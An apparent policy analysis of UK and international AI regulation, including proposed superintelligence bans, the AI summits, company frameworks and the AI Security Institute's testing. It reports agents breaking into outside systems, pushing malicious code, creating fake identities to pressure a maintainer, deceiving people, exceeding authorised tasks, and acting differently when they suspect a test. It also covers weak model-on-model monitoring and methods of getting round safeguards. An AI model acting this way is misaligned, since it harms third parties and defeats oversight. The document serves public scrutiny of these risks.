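Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee, introduced the narrower and much harsher Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, six days before the committee published its report. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted the bill. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI, and that building it would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, makes a similar case by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being switched off.

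ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the US by Sanders and Casar, has a much lower threshold and would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

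Nobody can be sure a system meets ControlAI's definition until the system exists, when a ban may come too late. The draft therefore also restricts the steps that might lead to such a system. It lists four "precursor skills", each exercised without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Ministers would have to set precautions that stop developers from materially improving these skills. The draft also bans automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI without people approving each stage.

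The main offence is intentionally or recklessly working on superintelligence, or on something that facilitates it. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. A company that had spent billions on training might fear losing the model more than the fine. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, and every supplier would have to report suspected offences.

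This goes much further than the bill's title suggests. Work designed to make an AI system materially better at any of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A British company that trained an agent to break into its clients' systems and find weaknesses before criminals did could therefore be committing the main offence. Even a developer that improved a model's hacking by accident would face a presumption that its work had created a substantial risk, although a prosecutor would still have to show that it had handled the risk unreasonably. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems this year, so the question of liability would arise for almost any better successor. The draft would probably end most frontier AI development in Britain, and many of its supporters may want that.

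The draft bill aims to prevent superintelligence only "within the United Kingdom", so it would not have covered the agents that OpenAI was running in America. It therefore also requires the government to seek an international ban. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham to support the bill and ask him to pursue such an agreement through the G20 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

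*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. This is a conclusion more than a reason, but Lloyd had given a fuller reason in the January debate on superintelligence. She said that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, and that Britain's security depends on being competitive in AI. Her first point is a weak argument against precautions, because people often take precautions when they are unsure. Her second is stronger against a ban in Britain alone, which would end the country's frontier research while research elsewhere continued.

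Private members' bills very rarely become law, and this one is unlikely to without the government's support. Its second reading was set for 13 November.

### Licences, shutdown powers and a permanent AISI

Licensing would be less drastic than a ban. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for advanced AI to be licensed. A developer would have to show an authority that its model was safe before getting approval to go ahead, and the main sanction would be refusing or withdrawing the licence. The licence's scope would matter, because a licence to release models would not have covered the research models that attacked Hugging Face, but a licence to train models, or to run them inside the company, could have. The authority would also need to know how much risk is acceptable,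 and the first gap the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies is that nobody has defined this.

Other proposals are for emergencies. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres when national security is at risk (Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Sobel had proposed a similar last-resort power in the Commons with support from more than ten MPs, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. These powers would bind the operators of data centres in Britain, and only after a minister gave an order. If a dangerous model were running in Virginia, a minister could perhaps cut off British users but could not stop it. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the power has limits, because a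 superintelligent system would be more capable than the people trying to contain it.

PauseAI UK (2026), another campaign group, told MPs in January that the cyber bill did not require operators of critical infrastructure to be able to switch off their AI systems or to have a fallback. An electricity company might therefore keep a compromised system running to avoid a blackout. On this view, a shutdown power is useful only if operators have had a duty to prepare for it. PauseAI UK also wanted the national cyber incident team to send AISI relevant technical information within 72 hours whenever AI had played a material part in an incident.

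Tarassenko proposed making AISI an independent body by statute. His bill would have set out its role in testing models before and after release, and in advising government and Parliament, but it was not drawn in the ballot that gives private members' bills time for debate. As he described it, the bill would mainly have bound the government, which could not have closed AISI without going back to Parliament. It would not necessarily have forced a developer to hand over a model. "Putting AISI on a statutory footing" can mean protecting it from ministers or giving it power over companies, which are separate reforms.

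### Enforcing the laws that already exist

Some people agree that rules should be binding but think enough already exist. The EU can already fine frontier developers, California and New York have passed laws aimed at them, and the big companies do business in all three places. Another statute would take years to pass, and a new regulator would then have to learn its job. On this view, governments would do better to enforce the laws they have, firmly and soon.

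Lord Black, a Conservative peer who chairs a news publishers' association, made a British version of this argument in June. He wants more legislation eventually, but said that existing competition and copyright law "simply needs to be enforced" as a starting point. He cited Google, which had just announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control over how it uses their work. It did so after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. Black took this as proof that big technology companies do not flee from proportionate rules.

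This is a good argument for enforcing existing laws first, particularly as nobody yet knows how well the EU's powers work. It is a less convincing reason for Britain to do nothing more. California's law doesn't require developers to report incidents to the British government, and British ministers can't order the European Commission to open an investigation. Even in Black's own example, Parliament first had to pass a new law giving the competition regulator those powers.

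### Harm that AI is already doing

Civil-liberties groups often want binding rules too, but worry that laws about catastrophe will neglect people AI is already harming. Privacy International wrote in its *response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025) that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in the UK "with this level of abandon". It complained that for nearly a decade the government had kept introducing AI tools while missing chances to create a legal basis for them. In October 2025 a witness told a committee that the government's promised bill was expected to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and would be too narrow to deal even with systems like ChatGPT, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

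The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that made sexualised images of women and girls, profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and marked workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Holmes spoke of young people who are rejected for jobs by AI and never know it was involved. A ban on superintelligence would not give any of these people an explanation or compensation.

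Someone can make this objection and still believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is about how Parliament uses its limited time, and Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. The Joint Committee's solution was to put both kinds of harm into one bill. This works for some duties, such as requiring developers to disclose a model's known faults, which would help both an employer using it to sort job applications and an agency worried about cyber attacks. But a law for the few companies that train frontier models would not cover a small firm selling facial recognition to shops, and a law that covered both would take longer to write.

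### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much economic growth is worth giving up for safety. Evidence could help to settle five others:

1. **Do companies keep promises that cost them something?** Tarassenko said that AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. But PauseAI UK notes that Google DeepMind did not give AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.
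2. **Does testing work without compulsion?** Lloyd told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. A harder test would be a case in which AISI found a serious fault and the developer wanted to release the model anyway.
3. **Do existing powers apply before a model's release?** In Britain they mostly don't, according to the Joint Committee. If the EU's do, despite its exemption for research, the case for simply enforcing existing law becomes much stronger.
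4. **Do fines deter developers?** The maximum fine in Sobel's bill follows the formula in the Online Safety Act. If fines of that size don't change what developers do, the argument for prison terms or for destroying the model becomes stronger.
5. **Can one country act alone?** Markham thinks not, while Black thinks Google's response to the competition regulator shows that it can. Google had a reason to comply, because it wanted to keep its British users. That reason would be weaker for rules on training, which a developer can do abroad.

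## What companies promised at the AI summits and what they did

The AI summits are a good test of whether companies keep burdensome promises, because the promises are in writing and one had a deadline. None of the four summits created a duty that a court or regulator could enforce. The summit texts were largely about preventing catastrophe in 2023 and 2024, but by 2026 they were mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

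### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Every government at the first summit, including those of the US and China, signed its declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says that the signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that harm could come from "unintended issues of control" as well as deliberate misuse.

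The governments were much vaguer about what they would do. They "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and accept that each country may take its own approach. A government could keep these commitments without passing a law or testing a model.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, reached a more practical agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they acknowledged that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after release, and that governments had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders did some of the testing. The UK launched what is now AISI as its contribution.

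This statement introduced the idea of pre-release access to the summits, but no company promised to hand over any particular model. The statement was the British chair's account of what participants had "recognised". It also gave each government a role mainly in testing models developed in its own country, and most frontier models are developed in the US. That mattered later, when British politicians accused Google of breaking its word.

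### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit (2024), where leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

No other summit text is as specific about loss of control. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The part about getting around safeguards describes fairly well what OpenAI's agents did two years later. The ministers also planned to work out at what point such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the talks but is not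 among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason.

The companies made the more demanding promises. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China, whose government had signed nothing in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to:

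1. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
3. monitor how close its models are to those thresholds;
4. go on developing and deploying a model only if the risk that remains after safeguards is below the thresholds, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it at all;
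5. publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit.

The fourth promise is the important one because it covers development as well as release. On paper, it therefore applies inside the company, where the incidents of 2026 happened. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the thresholds as points "beyond which they won't release their models".

But the company chooses the threshold, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Its approach may "evolve" if it explains the change publicly, so a company whose model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model without obviously breaking its promise. The company may also withhold commercially sensitive information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm, and it would presumably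 judge that too.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would "obviously" have to add regulation, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for national laws. Sunak went further than the text of the commitments, saying they would "ensure" transparency and accountability.

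### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who organised it, said that talk of safety tends to dwell on risks and keeps people from "being on the front foot". She added that after two summits, people needed to see more than another meeting (Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*). She also said there was no evidence at the time that AI could escape human control. Trust in AI became one of five themes, alongside work, culture, public-interest AI and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*.

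Widening the agenda had some merit. Most countries have no frontier developer, and governments had reason to care about jobs and about data centres' energy use, which no earlier summit had discussed. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), along with the EU and the African Union Commission. That was about twice as many signatories as at Bletchley.

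It did very little for safety, however. The signatories praised the first two summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the ministers' plan to propose some. It also doesn't record which companies had published frameworks, although they were due by that summit. The newsletter Transformer wrote in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris ignored the earlier promises "entirely". That is slightly unfair, since the statement does note them, but nobody followed them up.

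The US and the UK refused to sign the final statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*), and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the US had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk or AI's effects on the environment. The final statement leaves out existential risk but covers the environment.

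The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The official explanation was plausible at the time, because the text contains little on security, but it became less convincing a year later, when the UK signed a declaration in New Delhi that is no clearer on governance or security.

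### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and gave it the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". It was the first summit in the series held outside the richer countries, and the Indian government wanted to discuss what AI could do for development. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked this and said no credible summit in the West would have had such a motto (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

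The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 90 countries as signatories, including the US, the UK, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It contains little that a government would object to. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note" of items such as a collection of successful AI projects and a handbook on training workers. The word "risk" does not appear, though it appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement.

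Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a separate set of New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which also moved away from the subject of the earlier summits. They promised to publish anonymised statistics about how people use their models and to improve testing in languages that the industry has neglected. The second promise has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in a language with less training data. But neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Perrigo noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

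Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, was more positive, hoping the commitments would begin a process leading to binding agreements (Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). That process would need US participation, but the White House official Michael Kratsios had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

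India's minister for electronics expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, so the summit may have served its host well. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Perrigo that the lack of progress on safety came from most governments at a summit having nothing to bargain with, since frontier development happens almost entirely in the US and China.

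Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. After the incidents of 2026, governments began efforts outside the summit series, such as the Paris Call in November and Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact.

### The frameworks companies published

METR counted three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that already had detailed policies of the promised kind when the companies signed in Seoul. For these three leaders, the commitment mainly confirmed what they were already doing, so one has to look for its effect among the other signatories.

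The deadline did have an effect. By March 2025, a month after it passed, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also listed frameworks from Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, bringing the total to ten of the original 16 signatories. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit and Amazon on the day the summit opened, which suggests that the deadline mattered to them. Up to six signatories missed it: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They suffered no penalty, and the governments that had announced the deadline did not name them in the Paris statement.

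xAI shows how a company can meet a deadline without doing much. The document it published for the summit was a draft, which it promised to replace within three months. It missed that date too, and the finished version came out in August 2025.

METR (2025) found that the early frameworks it first studied all used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could automate AI research. They also described tests for those capabilities, and extra security and release restrictions for models that came close to the thresholds. This was more than most governments legally required of developers at the time.

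But a framework binds a company only until the company decides to change it. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, and it argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

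Both companies explained their reasoning publicly, so they kept the Seoul promise on transparency. It is harder to say whether they kept the promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot control, because neither has announced that it has such a model. Their reasoning about competition is the same argument that campaigners for binding rules make.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. More than 60 British politicians signed a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK coordinated the letter. TIME reported in August 2025 that AISI had not had access to the model before its release. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI,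 had examined Gemini 2.5. Both statements can be true, since AISI could have tested the model after its release.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on how strictly the Seoul text is read. On a strict reading, Google did not have to show AISI anything before release. Companies agreed in Seoul to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", and the text lists independent evaluators and "home governments" as examples of who might carry out those tests. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the US, although the British announcement listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind" and DeepMind is in London.

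The complaint about openness is stronger. The companies promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models, and a document published three weeks after release can't help anyone judge at the time whether the release is safe. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting on each model, so Google could answer this complaint too.

A court would eventually decide what "as appropriate" means in a statute. The Seoul commitments name nobody to interpret them, so the politicians could write to Google, Google could disagree, and the matter ended there. The letter may still have had some influence. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026, but nobody outside the company can know whether the criticism contributed.

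### Scoring companies on their pledges

One dispute about one model is weak evidence about the whole industry. The broadest evidence comes from an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies from 2023 onwards. These included outside testing and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Researchers turned each commitment into a list of things a company should have done, then scored the companies on what was publicly known about their practices.

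OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to do better. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most of the promises were possible to keep. But for five, at least one company scored zero, and scores for the security of model weights were especially poor.

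These numbers measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to describe how, and would score badly for it. The link with Frontier Model Forum membership is also hard to interpret. Membership might make companies more careful, or the companies that join might be the large ones, which have staff to write reports and frontier models to write about. Scores of this kind also don't measure whether a company would hold back a profitable model that it thought dangerous, which is the subject of the most important Seoul promise.

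### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI did hold a model back. On 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

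During the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

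No regulator ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and doing so must have been expensive. Frontier developers lose customers when a rival has a better model, and Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in at least one independent ranking that autumn. The decision is close to what the companies promised in Seoul, and it is the best evidence so far that a company will sometimes hold back a model without being forced.

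It is weaker evidence that the promise was the cause. OpenAI had just had a very public failure, and another would have damaged it with customers as well as governments. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI faced legal pressure too, although it was under no order to act. California's law on frontier AI had been in force since January and the European Commission had just gained its enforcement powers, so the company knew when it made its decision that regulators could act later.

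The pauses were also short, one lasting about two weeks and the other eleven days. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company may have fixed the problems quickly, or it may have been unwilling to wait much longer. To tell which, an outsider would need both models' test results and the standard that the first model failed.

So voluntary promises seem to work best when a company's leaders are already worried about a model and the public is watching. In March 2025, by contrast, Google evidently thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to release, and waiting for AISI would have set it back against its rivals. Google may well have been right about the model. But a promise of outside testing is most useful when a company is wrongly confident that a model is safe, which is also when it will see the least reason to wait.

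### The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

The summits' most useful products may be the ones that required no action from developers. After Bletchley, the UK commissioned a scientific review, chaired by Bengio, of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts across 30 countries.

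The 2025 International AI Safety Report has held up well. PauseAI UK quotes its passage on AI that could gain "unauthorised access to digital systems" and find ways to evade human oversight. About eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents gained such access in earnest. An October 2025 update added that some systems had behaved strategically during testing. It also said that the field moves too fast for one report a year. A second full edition appeared in February 2026.

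The report gave governments good warning, but they were not obliged to read it. According to RUSI, the organisers in Paris put discussion of the report in a back room. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions it. A shared account of the evidence can still make it harder for a minister to say that nobody saw a risk coming.

The other lasting result is a group of government bodies that can test models. Ten countries and the EU agreed that it was important to work together on the science of AI safety in an annex to the Seoul declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada then launched their own institutes, and the EU gave the role to its AI Office, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The ministers in Seoul planned for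 the institutes to share test data and methods, which should save the smaller ones from inventing everything themselves.

Before 2023 almost no government had staff who could examine a frontier model, so the institutes are a real gain, and they have lasted longer than the summits' focus on safety. But the summit texts gave them no right to access any model.

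## What the UK AI Security Institute can do without legal powers

The Economist has called Britain the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Unlike most inspectors, AISI cannot demand access, so it relies on developers to share their models. It also cannot make them delay a release or fix a problem, and it cannot fine anyone. It has still learned more about frontier models than most regulators, because it has skilled staff and developers have usually cooperated.

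### Origins and budget

The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. The government set up a taskforce that year with an initial £100 million, and at Bletchley in November Sunak announced that a permanent institute would take over its work.

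In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Loss of control over AI remained part of its work, and a month later the institute published its approach to technical solutions for that risk.

More than 100 technical specialists work at AISI, some of whom came from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI. The latest Budget provided £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will get only part of it.

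### How a test works

A test begins when a developer agrees to provide a model. AISI's staff usually use it over the internet while it stays on the developer's computers, so the developer controls which version they get and for how long. The staff often also want a version with its safeguards switched off, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every request to hack.

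The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. In longer tests, the model works as an agent on a task such as breaking into a simulated company network, and AISI compares its performance with that of human experts and earlier models. AISI has also studied whether a model's help lets novices succeed at biology laboratory work. Other staff attack the safeguards, trying to make the model answer questions it should refuse.

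After testing a model, AISI sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The public may not see the results until after the model is released. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. The two institutes published their results 28 days after the upgraded Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

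The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it cannot publish its methods in full because the work is sensitive. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. But it means outsiders have to take some of the institute's conclusions on trust.

### What testing has achieved

AISI's work on safeguards has had the most visible effect. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, AISI found seven general methods of getting round its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened those protections. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's first public report on trends, Narayan presented this as the way the institute normally works. AISI's experts found such a method for every system they tested, though the time they needed rose from minutes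 to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because developers also test their own safeguards. And safeguards that take an expert several hours to break would not stop a determined attacker.

AISI also produces some of the best public measurements of what models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of its tests. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI found the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. That change raises the growth in task length from nearly threefold a year to more than fivefold. The strongest models since then have improved faster still.

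Testing can put outsiders at risk. In the tests AISI disclosed in August, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI behaved in unsanctioned ways. AISI made this public within about a week, while OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

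### Who decides whether AISI gets a model

No British law gives AISI a right to access companies' models, so it relies on companies' promises to provide access. At the Bletchley summit, companies agreed in principle to government testing. Since February 2025, the government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that describe cooperation with AISI, but these are not legally binding.

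The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies," in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

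The security argument has some force, since anyone with a model that is good at finding software flaws can exploit them before others fix them. That would justify a short delay, but hardly a permanent bar on a close ally. The request may not explain everything either. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

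By 11 October the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could cooperate again but still had no duty to do so.

Narayan made the statement about working "to retain access" the next day. The talks had run from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. Given the timing, "retain" almost certainly meant persuading American officials to drop their objection and the companies to keep cooperating. The only model Narayan named as under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reports about the White House request had named OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of November, AISI also had results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

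Access can also be incomplete without anyone refusing it. The blogger Zvi reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later found a substantial gap between that version's abilities and the final one's. Testers who see only an early version may therefore underestimate the model that customers get. AISI reportedly had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release.

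A more general problem is that developers use their most capable models internally for months before outside testers see them, and may never release some of them. AISI's directors made this point to the prime minister in November, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises their letter.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham asked AISI to publish the four-page letter the day after its date. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain".

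Part of their evidence concerns speed. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. But the companies supplied their own figures, and METR's estimate also relies on their internal data. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow as well as speed up.

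The evidence on oversight is more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. Developers therefore rely on models to check other models. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra as a checker, the model missed 19% of the known violations in another model's work. It missed 51% when AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

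The directors say there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This doesn't mean that models usually misbehave. Engineers can't guarantee that an aircraft engine will never fail either, but they can run engines for thousands of hours and estimate how often they will. It is much harder to estimate how often a model will misbehave if it can tell when it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of AISI's runs, although AISI had tried to disguise them, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. Giving AISI more powers would not solve this problem.

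A medicines regulator that reached a similar conclusion about a drug could refuse or suspend its licence, but AISI could only warn the prime minister, the developers and, once Burnham had agreed, the public. Burnham cited the warning when he called for an international agreement, but developers can still choose how to respond to it. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan had already told them, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Each company decides for itself what "adequately" means, and the advice does not cover a model that thousands of agents inside the company already use.

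The letter's findings also affect which powers would be worth having. An order to fix a model is of limited use if nobody knows how to fix it, and a right to test models shortly before release would apply only after months of internal use. Powers to examine models during those months, and to restrict their use until the monitoring improved, would be more useful.

### Whether legal powers would help

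Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Proposals to legislate for AISI threaten its relationship with developers only if they would give it power over companies.

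The events of that month are the best argument for a legal right of access. Such a right would also let AISI ask for the final version of a model, instead of accepting whichever one the developer offered, and criticise a company without worrying about whether it would get the next model. There is no sign that AISI has softened a finding to protect its access, but outsiders would struggle to tell because it doesn't publish all its methods.

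Opponents reply that compulsion would end the cooperation that makes the tests worthwhile. When AISI tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute internal policy documents, versions of the agent with protections switched off, and the reasoning of the system that watches for dangerous requests. A company compelled by statute might provide only the model, and its engineers might speak less freely to people whose notes could lead to a fine.

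This would be a loss, but legal powers do not always have that effect. Drug companies routinely ask medicines regulators for scientific advice, partly because those regulators can refuse them a licence. Voluntary cooperation is also vulnerable, since a request from the White House was enough to put it in doubt.

Parliament could make companies less wary of an AISI with legal powers by keeping testing separate from punishment, as Britain does in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has the legal power to obtain evidence after a crash, but it does not assign blame, and a separate authority regulates the airlines. AISI could have a legal right to see models and records, while another body had the power to halt a model or fine its developer. Companies would still be somewhat guarded, because AISI's findings might reach that other body.

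It therefore seems worth giving AISI a right of access to models, but not the power to impose fines itself. The right of access would still be hard to use for a model that a foreign developer never meant to sell in Britain.
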